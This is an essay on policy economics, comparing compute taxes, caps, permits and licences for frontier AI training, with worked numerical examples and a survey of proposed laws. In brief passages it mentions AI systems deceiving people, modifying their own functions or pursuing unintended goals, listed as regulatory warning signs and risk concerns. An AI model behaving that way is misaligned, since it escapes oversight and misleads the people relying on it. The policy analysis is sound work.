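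Some evidence suggests that gains from better algorithms depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) starts from an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient over a decade, and finds that the gain could be as small as twentyfold in tiny runs of 10^16 FLOP. Most of the measured gain at larger scales came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A lab that stays small would miss part of the benefit of a change like that.

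Other evidence suggests that progress is coming increasingly from better methods rather than more compute. According to Globaia's summary of an October 2026 estimate, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, guesses that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2024–25, mostly because AI helps its researchers. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. But if progress as a whole is now twice as fast, the delay in reaching a given ability is half as long.

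### A constant rate works once

Under a constant 100% tax with ε at 1, every run is half as large as it would have been, but runs still grow fivefold a year. The labs therefore stay five months behind where they would have been without the tax, from the first year through the tenth.

To slow the growth of training runs, a government has to keep raising the tax rate. Halving growth on a logarithmic scale, from fivefold to about 2.2-fold a year, requires the taxed price to rise about 2.2-fold a year relative to the untaxed price. Starting from zero, the tax would be 124% after one year, 400% after two, about 1,000% after three and 2,400% after four. A lab would then take four years to reach a run 25 times today's largest, compared with two years without a tax and two years and five months under a constant 100% tax. If ε is only 0.5, the relative price has to rise fivefold a year, and the tax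 reaches 2,400% after two years. A legislature seems unlikely to keep to either schedule.

A tax fixed in dollars per FLOP would rise relative to the price of compute as compute got cheaper. Suppose the tax starts out equal to that price and chips deliver 49% more compute for the same money each year. After five years the tax is more than seven times the price of compute, and the delay has grown from 5 months to about 16. Growth in run size slows towards 3.5-fold a year, the rate at which spending grows. This effect depends on falling prices, so in the spring of 2026, when chip rents were rising, a fixed tax would have shrunk relative to the price of compute.

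Forecasts by Whitfill and colleagues show how much more a change in the growth of compute matters than a one-time shift. They use METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that an AI agent completes 50% of the time. In their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. OpenAI's projections from 2025 have compute growth slowing around 2028. In the model, this slowdown would delay agents that complete month-long tasks 50% of the time from 2029 to 2033, and those that succeed 80% of the time by seven years.

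Those are years rather than months, but the model excludes the possibility that AI speeds up its own development without more chips, and the experimental check covers only two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. OpenAI's spending plans have also grown since. It told investors in February 2026 that it would spend about $600 billion on compute, and a July presentation raised that to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

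### How strongly do labs respond to price?

The delay is proportional to ε, and nobody seems to have measured ε for frontier training. The nearest published figure is 1.42, in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), but it comes from a simulation and describes customers' demand for tokens.

Theoretical values of ε range from 0 to about 2. A lab with a fixed budget has an ε of 1, because doubling the price of compute halves the amount it can buy. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) models a monopolist that chooses its model size, the amount of training data and the number of tokens it sells. If cost is the firm's only constraint, the most profitable model size and amount of data each rise at most in proportion to FLOP per dollar, under the paper's default assumption about demand. Run size depends on their product, so ε is at most about 2. This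 upper bound is loose, since solving the paper's profit equation for very cheap compute gives an ε close to 1.

If the lab has already used all the data there is, the best size of run depends on the data alone, and ε is 0. A taxed lab would do the same run and pay more for it.

The data on AI training don't show that labs ignore prices. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year by Epoch AI's count, which is within the 4.1-fold limit that Hao and Merrill's default model sets for a profit-maximising firm. Hao and Merrill conclude that training compute, at fivefold a year, grows faster than the model allows, but they are comparing growth in FLOP with a limit in dollars.

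Labs' past behavior suggests that they would respond only weakly to a tax at first. Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale, as described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), links the company's results to compute that it bought 12 to 18 months ahead and that "did not fluctuate with in-period demand". Peterson cites a Reuters count of at least $518 billion in infrastructure obligations, of which Anthropic must pay about 80% whether or not it uses the capacity. A new tax on chips would therefore do little to change how much compute Anthropic has next year. It would matter more as contracts run out, and sooner for the chips Anthropic rents from SpaceXAI, because either side can end that deal with 90 days' notice from early 2027.

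Contracts don't determine how the chips are used, though. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool, so a tax on training could lead it to move chips to serving customers very quickly. But training already costs Anthropic far more than the chips' rent, because it has more demand than it can serve and gives up revenue on every chip it uses for training. In the first half of 2026, it earned $16.3 billion while spending $2.4 billion on serving customers. The next customer is presumably worth less than the average one, but suppose a dollar of computing would still bring in $3. A 100% tax on training then raises its real cost by a third, from $3 to $4, which delays a given run size by about two months instead of five.

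Labs also keep buying compute when shortages raise its price. When Anthropic runs out, it buys more at short notice and pays more per unit. In the spring of 2026 it agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, and Epoch AI thinks it may be paying a large premium. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute that year even though chip rents were rising.

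The labs' own demand probably pushed the price up, so this apparent indifference to price isn't a clean test. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that rising compute prices would be expected if algorithms were improving faster than the supply of chips was growing. Measuring ε requires a price change that the labs didn't cause.

Capital is the other limit. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualised revenue had stayed at that level for two months and that the fourth quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's projections. Spending still sped up. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge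 to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company will burn more cash in 2026 than it had forecast, and Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that it will burn another $40 billion in 2027.

So current income doesn't limit OpenAI's spending, but its investors' willingness to keep funding it could. If they refused to cover the tax on top of OpenAI's other costs, its budget would be fixed and its ε would be about 1, at least for a tax on all its compute. Anthropic has more room, since it still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it raised, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

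ε seems most likely to be close to 0 in the first year and between 0.5 and 1 after several years. Better evidence may be coming, because in December The Information also reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. If rents fall because of a glut, what the labs do with the cheaper compute will show more about ε than the spring of 2026 did.

### The overhang

Critics say short pauses waste the time they gain. Suppose a government bans larger runs for six months. Chips and methods keep improving and investors keep their money, so when the ban ends, labs can jump to runs about 2.2 times as large as before. If better methods triple what a given amount of compute can achieve each year, effective compute jumps almost fourfold. This stored-up potential, called the overhang, makes progress after a pause faster than it would otherwise have been.

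felipecalerof adds a point about timing. Preparation is most useful in a "critical window", when models are close to a dangerous ability and researchers can study something like the real thing. A pause that ends before the window opens gives no extra time inside it. It may even shorten that time if the catch-up growth happens there. Low constant taxes have a related weakness. They move the start and the end of the window by the same few months, so the window is no longer than before.

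The AI boom began with a compute overhang. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to AI chips. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023, and has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since.

The formula supports felipecalerof's point that a tax relieves some of the pressure behind an overhang. Under a fixed ceiling, the gap between the runs labs do and the runs they would like to do grows fivefold a year, reaching 25-fold after two years. With ε at 1, a constant 100% tax keeps the gap at twofold, so runs double once if a later government repeals the tax. A smaller gap also makes the rule easier to enforce, because labs have less to gain by breaking it.

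The overhang argument is weaker in an industry that is already short of chips, as felipecalerof concedes. It is also weaker against long restrictions, because chip makers improve partly by producing in volume, and years of lower demand would slow that improvement. The argument is therefore a much stronger objection to a six-month pause than to a five-year limit.

### The brake that wears out

A tax can lose its effect as a lab's revenue outgrows its computing costs, which is a weakness for anyone who wants to keep models below a particular level. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was almost 15 times what it had been a year earlier, while its computing costs had only quadrupled, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The company could have paid the same tax rate much more easily in 2026 than in 2025.

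If ε is 1, the price including tax would have to rise fivefold a year to hold the largest run at today's size. This would require a tax of 400% after one year, 2,400% after two and 12,400% after three. Long before then, hardly anyone would pay it, and the tax would effectively be a ban, with the added risk that the government sets the rate too low each year.

A steadier tax rate suits a government that mainly wants more time and would accept larger models eventually. But if growth speeds up because AI systems help build their successors, that rate will produce less delay just when time matters most.

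### Would a 100% surtax on chips cost only months?

An old claim on AI forums is that a worldwide 100% surtax on AI chips would delay advanced AI by only months, because effective compute doubles more than once a year. With exactly one doubling a year and ε at 1, the formula gives a delay of 12 months. Growth is now much faster, so the claim is easier to defend. The delay is three months if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and less if it grows 30-fold.

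The surtax is also weaker than a tax on computing, because the cost of an hour of computing includes electricity, buildings and networks as well as chips. If chips make up 60% of that cost, a 100% surtax raises the price by 60% and delays a training run of a given size by 3.5 months instead of 5. Chip makers may also absorb some of the surtax by cutting their prices. Chips that are already installed escape it, but their share of the total shrinks quickly. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and at that pace the old chips would provide only a third of the total a year later.

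The surtax applies to experiments as well as final runs, so it also slows progress in methods, and over several years it may slow the chip industry. But at today's growth in run size, a 100% tax causes more than a year's delay only if ε is above 2.3, which is higher than the ceiling in Hao and Merrill's default model. At the slower growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, the threshold would fall to 1.3, which is still higher than the labs' behaviour suggests.

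The claim therefore holds for a constant surtax. Some people who accept the arithmetic still think a delay of a few months is worthwhile, and a government with tests or safeguards nearly ready might agree. A delay of years would require a rate that rises every year or a limit on quantity.

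## Is a price or a limit the better tool when the danger is uncertain?

If a government knew exactly how labs respond to prices, it could get the same training runs from a tax or a limit. In practice it has to guess, so the better tool is the one that does less damage when the guess is wrong. With a tax, the government knows what a lab pays for one more unit of compute but not how large the runs will be, while with a limit it knows the size of the largest run but not how much the lab and its customers lose by staying under it.

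### Weitzman's formula

The standard analysis of this choice is Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), which considers a regulator that sets either one price or one quantity and cannot change it for a while. A regulator that could adjust continually would have no reason to prefer either. The paper covers any activity a government might want to control. For AI training, the government wants more restraint, meaning compute that a lab gives up. The benefit of restraint is the harm it prevents, and its cost is what the lab and its customers lose.

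Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price is:

Δ = (σ² × B″) ÷ (2 × C″²) + σ² ÷ (2 × C″)

The last column gives the values for an example that follows, in millions of dollars and units of 10^26 FLOP.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | How much better society does, on average, with the best price than with the best quantity | 15 |
| σ² | The regulator's average squared error about the cost of one more unit of restraint | 40² = 1,600 |
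| C″ | How much the cost of one more unit rises with each unit given up | 40 |
| B″ | How much the benefit of one more unit changes with each unit given up (negative, because the first cuts prevent the most harm) | −10 |

The first term of the formula is negative and measures the extra harm from not knowing how large the runs will be. The second is positive and measures what society saves when the lab, which knows its own costs, chooses how far to cut. A price is better than a limit if C″ is larger than the absolute value of B″.

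Uncertainty about the harm doesn't appear in the formula. A government that underestimates the danger sets its tax too low or its limit too high, and on average the two errors are equally bad. Adar and Griffin (1976), in *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments*, also found that taxes, standards and auctioned pollution rights do equally well when only the damage is uncertain. So not knowing how dangerous a training run is doesn't, by itself, favor either tool. The choice depends on how fast the harm rises with the size of a run and how badly the government might misjudge the labs.

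### When harm rises gently

Lab A from the earlier example pays $100 million per 10^26 FLOP, and a 100% tax cuts its run from 10^27 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose the government has misjudged how much the lab earns from a bigger model, and the true gain per doubling is equally likely to be 20% higher or 20% lower than estimated. The lab then trains at 6 × 10^26 or 4 × 10^26 FLOP under the tax, but at 5 × 10^26 FLOP in both cases if the government sets that as a limit instead.

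Suppose that, at this size, another 10^26 FLOP does $100 million of expected harm, and each further 10^26 FLOP does $10 million more than the last. With the values from the table, the formula gives −5 + 20, so the tax does better by $15 million.

Working through the two cases gives the same answer. If the lab's gain is high, it trains one unit more under the tax than under the limit. That unit is worth about $120 million to the lab after compute costs and does about $105 million of harm. If the gain is low, the lab trains one unit less under the tax, which costs it about $80 million and prevents about $95 million of harm. In both cases, the tax does $15 million better than the limit. It would lose this advantage if the harm from an extra unit rose by more than $40 million with each unit trained, instead of $10 million.

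### When harm jumps

Suppose instead that any run above 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP also brings a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $2 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Weitzman's formula assumes smooth curves, so it doesn't apply to a sudden jump in harm, but we can compare the tax and the limit directly. Under the tax, Lab A crosses the danger point whenever its gain is high, which is half the time. The expected loss from disaster therefore averages $1 billion, and the limit does better by about $985 million.

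The government could raise the tax to $118 million per unit, which would keep Lab A at 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP even when its gain is high. With only these two cases, that tax does slightly better than the limit. But the government has to know that its estimate of the lab's gain is off by at most 20%. If the gain might be double the estimate, a safe tax would have to be $264 million, and a lab with the expected gain would then train at only 2.75 × 10^26 FLOP, about half the size the government wanted. A limit needs no safety margin for errors in estimating the lab's gain.

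Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aeroplanes. Too few would mean disaster and extra ones would be useless, so it is better to order the flights than to offer a price and see how many turn up.

### What else tips the balance

The basic formula assumes that the regulator's errors about cost are unrelated to its errors about harm. With AI they are probably linked. If large models turn out more capable than expected, they will probably be more dangerous, but they will also earn more, so a taxed lab will train a bigger one. Weitzman shows that a link in this direction favours a limit over a price.

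Even a moderate link between what compute is worth to the lab and the harm it does can reverse the result. In the gentle example, suppose that when a unit of compute is worth $40 million more to the lab than the government expected, it also does $20 million more harm, and when it is worth $40 million less, it does $20 million less harm. The tax's $15 million advantage then becomes a $5 million disadvantage, so a limit can be the better tool even without a danger point.

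The government's uncertainty about how strongly labs respond to price also favors a limit, because it makes the size of taxed runs harder to predict. It enlarges the negative half of Weitzman's extended formula. Doubling that half in the gentle example would cut the tax's advantage from $15 million to $10 million, so this uncertainty matters less than the link between value and danger.

A tax has an advantage when it covers several labs. If some can cut back more cheaply than others, a common price leads those labs to make most of the cuts, whereas equal quotas apply regardless of cost. This benefit is large for thousands of factories with different machinery, but probably smaller for a handful of labs that compete for the same chips and customers, because their costs tend to rise and fall together.

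### Does the danger have an edge?

In his 2026 essay, felipecalerof applies the same reasoning to AI. He thinks caps suit misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) and catastrophic misuse, where a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Taxes suit unemployment and other social harms, which should grow more smoothly. He adds that a government that wants to prevent training runs above 10^27 FLOP would struggle to find the tax rate that does so. But a tax makes the cost to industry more predictable, while an overly strict cap could do more economic damage than the government was willing to risk.

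But the probability of an all-or-nothing disaster can rise gradually. A plane either crashes or doesn't, yet the chance of a crash rises steadily with the number of flights. A cap is the better tool only if the probability of a catastrophe jumps at some size of training run and the government knows roughly where.

If the regulator doesn't know where the danger point is, expected harm rises smoothly with compute instead of jumping. Suppose crossing that point causes $2 billion of harm, and it is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Each additional 10^26 FLOP then has a one-in-twenty chance of crossing it, and so adds the same $100 million of expected harm. A tax works best when harm rises smoothly like this. If the disaster were a thousand times worse, the right tax would be $100 billion per 10^26 FLOP. Lab A would cut its run to about 10^24 FLOP, and the tax would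 hardly differ from a ban.

Better training methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a dangerous ability. If they triple what a lab gets from each FLOP every year, an ability that takes 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.8 × 10^26 next year. A fixed limit of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would block that ability today but allow it next year. felipecalerof suggests restricting how fast capabilities grow, so that tests can catch a dangerous ability as it emerges. That is a good reason for a cap even when nobody knows where the danger starts, but the cap's value then depends on how well the tests work.

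Another argument for taxes is that they let the most valuable work continue and price out the rest. But felipecalerof concedes in a footnote that the companies willing to pay most may also be the riskiest, for example if they want the compute so that AI systems can improve AI software.

### Should the first lab pay more?

A carbon tax can charge everyone the same rate because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. A thousand drivers do about a thousand times as much harm as one. The harm from training runs may not add up this way. The first lab to reach a new level of ability creates a new danger, shows rivals what is possible and gives them a reason to follow, while a fifth lab that trains a similar model may add little danger.

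Suppose five labs each do one training run of the same size at a new level. The first run does $1 billion of expected harm, and each later run does $100 million. A uniform charge per FLOP that covers the total harm takes $280 million from each lab, so the first lab pays $720 million too little and each of the others pays $180 million too much. The charge therefore does too little to discourage the most harmful run, and it also discourages competition that does comparatively little harm.

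A government could instead tax only the compute by which a run exceeds the largest run so far. If the record is 10^27 FLOP and a lab trains at 1.5 × 10^27, it pays tax on the extra 5 × 10^26, and the next lab to train at that size pays nothing. Every lab then has a reason to let a rival go first, which slows the frontier without taxing the labs behind it.

This corrects the mispricing in the example, but the record would have to be public, and labs usually treat the size of their runs as confidential. The government would also have to decide whether foreign runs count. If they do, a lab abroad can raise the tax-free level for all domestic labs. A lab that advances through better methods rather than a bigger run would still pay nothing.

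At a flat rate, labs pay the same total whether they raise the record in one leap or in five small steps. If the rate rises with the size of each increase, small steps are cheaper, which might be an advantage because testers would see several intermediate models before the largest one.

Labs that reach a capability later plausibly do less harm than the leaders if the main worry is the race itself. This is much less plausible if the worry is theft or loss of control, because every extra lab with that capability adds to the danger. A charge on leaders alone would then encourage many labs to stay just behind the frontier.

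### Permits with a ceiling and a floor

A government can combine a tax with a limit. Roberts and Spence (1976) proposed a way to do this in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*. As Meunier, Montero and Ponssard (2016) describe it, the regulator issues a fixed number of tradable pollution permits, then issues more if their price reaches a set ceiling and buys some back if it falls to a set floor. California's carbon market has such a ceiling and floor. The scheme is a tax if the ceiling and floor are equal, and a plain limit if the ceiling is out of reach and the floor is zero, so the best combination can't do worse than either.

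Suppose Lab A holds permits for 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the government sells extra permits at $150 million per 10^26 FLOP. If the lab's gain per doubling is 20% higher than expected, another 10^26 is worth $140 million to it, so it stays at the limit. If the gain is twice as high as expected, another 10^26 is worth $300 million, and the lab buys enough permits to train at 8 × 10^26. If the government also buys permits back at $50 million per 10^26, a lab with half the expected gain would sell some and train at about 3.3 × 10^26.

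The price ceiling protects the economy if the limit turns out to be too strict, but it also lifts the limit just when large models prove most valuable, and perhaps most dangerous. A government worried that the danger rises sharply past some point should therefore leave out the ceiling. It can keep the price floor. The result is a hard limit with a minimum charge for compute below it, similar to felipecalerof's layered tax and cap.

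A tax rate that rises with the amount used is another compromise. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, find that the rate should rise more steeply when the regulator is less certain about costs across the industry, and less steeply when firms differ in ways the regulator can see.

### Why trading compute is harder than trading carbon

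Trading moves permits to whoever values them most, which lowers the cost of meeting a given cap on total training compute. But a cap on the total does not limit the size of the largest run. If five labs each receive permits for 2 × 10^26 FLOP and one buys all the others', it can use 10^27 FLOP in a single run without exceeding the cap.

felipecalerof is wary of copying carbon markets because, he argues, a FLOP used for frontier research is not interchangeable with one used in a startup. Economic theory supports him. According to *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, fixed quotas can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes, even if the exchange rate between permits reflects their expected benefits. When the goods are complements, tradable quotas are never the best instrument. If the danger comes from the largest training run anywhere,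 each lab's restraint complements the others', because one lab's restraint achieves little unless the others hold back too.

The most detailed proposal for trading compute has a different purpose. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, want to reduce emissions and help academics and smaller companies compete. Their allowances cover inference only. They fear that a blanket cap on compute for development would be harsh and unrealistic and would hurt research. Companies would get the allowances free, according to this formula:

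Allowance = FLOP the company uses × benchmark power per FLOP × adjustment factor

Efficient companies would have allowances left over to sell. But with an adjustment factor of 1, a company that exactly meets the benchmark receives enough allowances to cover all the FLOP it already uses. The scheme rewards efficiency much more than it limits computing, so it would be a poor model for a cap on frontier training.

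Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies use less compute under their scheme, but the proof takes the price of allowances as given. In their model, a company's best amount of compute is:

(k ÷ (a + b))^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

Here a is the cost of a FLOP, b is the price of an allowance to use one, and k measures how quickly extra compute improves performance. The number of free allowances, which isn't in the formula, determines whether a company buys or sells allowances, while the allowance price works exactly like a tax. If b equals a and k is 1, compute falls by 29%, as it would under a 100% tax with an elasticity of 0.5.

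A cap on training could also let labs save unused allowances for later years, but a lab could then save up for one enormous run. More generally, *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman, 2018) models firms that learn their future costs before the regulator does, and finds that either a fixed price or a fixed quantity always beats a system that lets firms move permits between years.

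### A tax that falls while nothing goes wrong

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) lets people learn over time whether the danger is real, which Weitzman's regulator never does. In the model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. After a disaster, some sectors can't switch back. If years pass without one, people gradually conclude that the technology is safe.

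It is best to adopt such a technology slowly, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage. Acemoglu and Lensman give an example with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and a 50% chance that a sector can't switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption is slower when the technology grows faster because a disaster would do more damage. In the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) state this result more cautiously, for damages that are large and proportional to the technology's productivity.

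Companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. The tax that corrects this is:

Tax = chance that a disaster is coming × yearly rate at which it would strike × chance of being unable to switch back × yearly damage that the company doesn't bear ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

With a discount rate of 4%, growth of 2.6% and unpaid damage equal to the company's yearly output, the tax is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 ÷ 0.014, or about 36% of output. If growth is 3.8% instead, the tax is 250% of output. In both cases the tax falls from the first year because confidence grows faster than the possible damage, but a government would need a rising rate to keep slowing the growth of training runs.

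The correct tax differs from sector to sector. A single rate can delay adoption but can't change the order in which sectors adopt, so it works fully only if the sectors that endanger society most are also the ones whose companies have the most to lose. Otherwise, temporarily banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors helps. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a uniform tax combined with such a ban generally does better than either alone.

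These results are about using a technology, so they apply only loosely to training. They also come from a model in which society is risk-neutral and learns at the same speed however many sectors adopt the technology. The assumption about learning fits frontier AI badly, because each larger AI model is to some extent a new technology, and several safe years with one are weak evidence about the next. If people can learn about a danger only by building something close to it, they also learn less by waiting than they would in the model.

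### Who knows what the damage would be?

A corrective tax requires an estimate of the damage. Rules that apply after the harm don't require that estimate in advance. In a formal model by Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, such rules, particularly liability, do better than advance restrictions in many scenarios.

A tax is attractive for harms a company can pay for, but much less so for a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles calculate the taxes that would lead developers to act efficiently, but stress that these are hard to apply when limited liability protects developers or when developers disagree about the risk. If a lab puts the chance of disaster at one in a million and a government puts it at one in a hundred, they will not agree on a tax rate, and neither can prove its estimate.

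Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, include catastrophic risk among the harms that AI imposes on outsiders, but recommend using taxes alongside other rules rather than in place of them. They also note that taxes can be easier to pass in the US, because Congress can enact them by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while other legislation often needs a supermajority in the Senate. A government might therefore adopt a tax even where a limit would work better.

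## What do a licence and a ban require that a tax does not?

A tax office needs to know how large a training run was and what rate applies. A licensing authority also has to judge whether a run is safe to start or a model safe to release, usually with less expertise than the lab applying. A government that bans large runs can skip that judgement, but it has to discover a forbidden run in time to stop it.

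### The steps of a licence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, contains a licensing scheme as well as a ban. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that any company building or selling systems trained with 10^25 FLOP or more would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the company would also have to submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it.

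An application would presumably state how large the run will be, what data it will use, where the chips are and who could copy the finished parameters. Evidence of safety is harder to supply because the model doesn't exist yet. The lab can only test its previous model and some smaller versions of the new one, and extrapolate. Drug regulators face the same problem with a new compound, and they approve trials one phase at a time. An AI regulator could likewise let a lab train up to a certain point, test the partly trained model, and only then allow the rest.

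The reviewers then need a standard. The Sanders–Casar bill lists warning signs, including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. Deception is a broad term, so a strict official could probably refuse many current models on that ground alone. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest a numerical limit instead. Outside assessors would estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and the government could require each company to keep its risk below 1% a month, which compounds to about 11% a year. Lifland and colleagues think such a system would be the best option if a government ran it well, but concede that risk estimates are subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could misuse it.

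The reviewers can attach conditions to an approval, such as stronger security or limits on who may use the model. If they refuse, the lab can change its plan and reapply, or go to court. Approval isn't final. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or shut it down, and that a company could lose its authorisation to operate. Such an order would do little about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, because nobody can recall the copies.

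### What a licence costs a lab

The lab pays for paperwork and tests, loses sales while it waits, and risks a refusal. In expectation:

Burden = compliance cost + chance of approval × months of delay × profit per month + chance of refusal × loss from a refusal

Suppose a new model will bring in $200 million of revenue a month, cost $50 million a month to serve, and sell for 18 months before something better replaces it. It then earns $2.7 billion after serving costs. The final training run costs $1 billion, which leaves a profit of $1.7 billion.

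Let compliance cost $20 million and the review take three months, and let the regulator refuse one application in ten. If the lab applies before training, a refusal costs it the $1.7 billion profit, and the burden in millions of dollars is:

20 + 0.9 × 3 × 150 + 0.1 × 1,700 = 595

If the lab has to apply after training, a refusal also wastes the $1 billion it spent on the run. This raises the loss from a refusal to $2.7 billion and the burden to $695 million. In both cases, delay is the largest part of the burden, at $405 million.

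| Length of review | Chance of refusal | Expected profit if the lab applies before the run | Expected profit if it applies before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence needed | – | $1,700 million | $1,700 million |
| Immediate approval | 0% | $1,680 million | $1,680 million |
| 3 months | 10% | $1,105 million | $1,005 million |
| 3 months | 60% | $480 million | No run |
| 12 months | 10% | No run | No run |

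With immediate approval, the licence is a $20 million fee, equivalent to a 2% tax on the run. With a year-long review, it is a ban in practice, even though the regulator approves nine applications in ten, because the model would miss most of its time on the market. A refusal rate of 60% stops the lab only if the decision comes after training, because the lab then risks $1 billion more than the $20 million it would risk by applying before training. In this example, a lab that must wait until after training for a decision gives up on the run once the chance of refusal passes about 55%.

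The example probably overstates the cost of delay. A lab can apply while it is still doing derisking runs, so part of the review adds no delay. If its rivals wait equally long, the model still gets its full 18 months on the market, though they start later.

A tax of about 60% on the final run would cost the lab as much as the licence, $595 million. The government would collect the tax, but nobody receives the sales a lab loses during a licence review, and customers wait three months for a better model. The public gains from the review only if it catches a danger or makes the labs more careful.

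A licence also affects the size of runs differently than a tax does. A tax charges the lab for every extra FLOP, while a licence is roughly as burdensome for a run just above the threshold as for one ten times larger. A lab therefore has a reason to stay just below the threshold or, if it is going to apply anyway, to make the run larger. Labs could end up doing fewer, bigger runs. A regulator could counter this by reviewing larger runs for longer.

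### Which proposals require permission?

Licensing had influential supporters in 2023. That May, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and have the power to withdraw licences. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop general-purpose models as sophisticated as GPT-4. Neither idea became law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 only required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

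Hawley and Blumenthal then moved from licensing to compulsory testing. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy. According to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills, the programme would run standardised and classified tests, including attempts to break a model's safeguards, and then give the developer formal reports on the risks. A developer would have to take part in the tests before deploying a model, but it wouldn't have to pass them. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. A 2026 draft from the Office of Sen. Blackburn includes a similar programme with compulsory participation.

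The laws already passed in California, New York and the EU require less, and none of them makes a lab wait for permission to train. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, make large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model passes 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can later demand that the company restrict or withdraw a dangerous model.

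Most federal proposals of 2026 also rely on disclosure and audits. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a system of safety frameworks and "independent verification organizations". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. An executive order that Trump signed in June lets labs show their models to the government before release, but ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that this is voluntary.

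Anthropic's draft bill would let the government stop a model, but only if it persuaded a federal judge. If officials were slow or lacked evidence, the model would go ahead, whereas under a licence it would wait. Of these American proposals since 2025, only the Sanders–Casar bill would make a lab wait for the government's approval.

China has had something close to a release licence since August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public. But the assessment mostly concerns what the chatbot may say, and doesn't restrict the size of a training run.

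### Do licences favour incumbents?

Critics of Altman's 2023 proposal suspected that he wanted a licence because OpenAI could afford one. Testing costs weigh more heavily on small runs than on large ones, and delay widens the gap. A start-up that has $300 million and spends $50 million a month uses up half its money during a three-month review, while an established lab keeps selling its previous model. A licensing authority also has discretion, which favours companies that know the officials and can shape the standards. In many American states, a company needs a "certificate of need" to open a hospital, and existing hospitals can oppose its application.

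Defenders of licensing reply that a well-placed threshold exempts small companies, and that the government can run the tests itself, as the Department of Energy would under the 2025 bill. A regulator could also require less of labs that trail the leaders. Since 1984, a company selling a generic drug in the United States has been able to rely on the original maker's evidence that the drug works. A lab that wants to train a model no more capable than one already on the market could get a similar shortcut, and the leaders would then bear most of the delay.

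This is a good answer on costs but a weaker one on discretion, because the shortcut's fairness depends on how officials decide which models are equivalent. The answer also depends on the threshold. At the prices used earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs between $22 million and $51 million, so the Sanders–Casar licence would apply to companies well behind the frontier.

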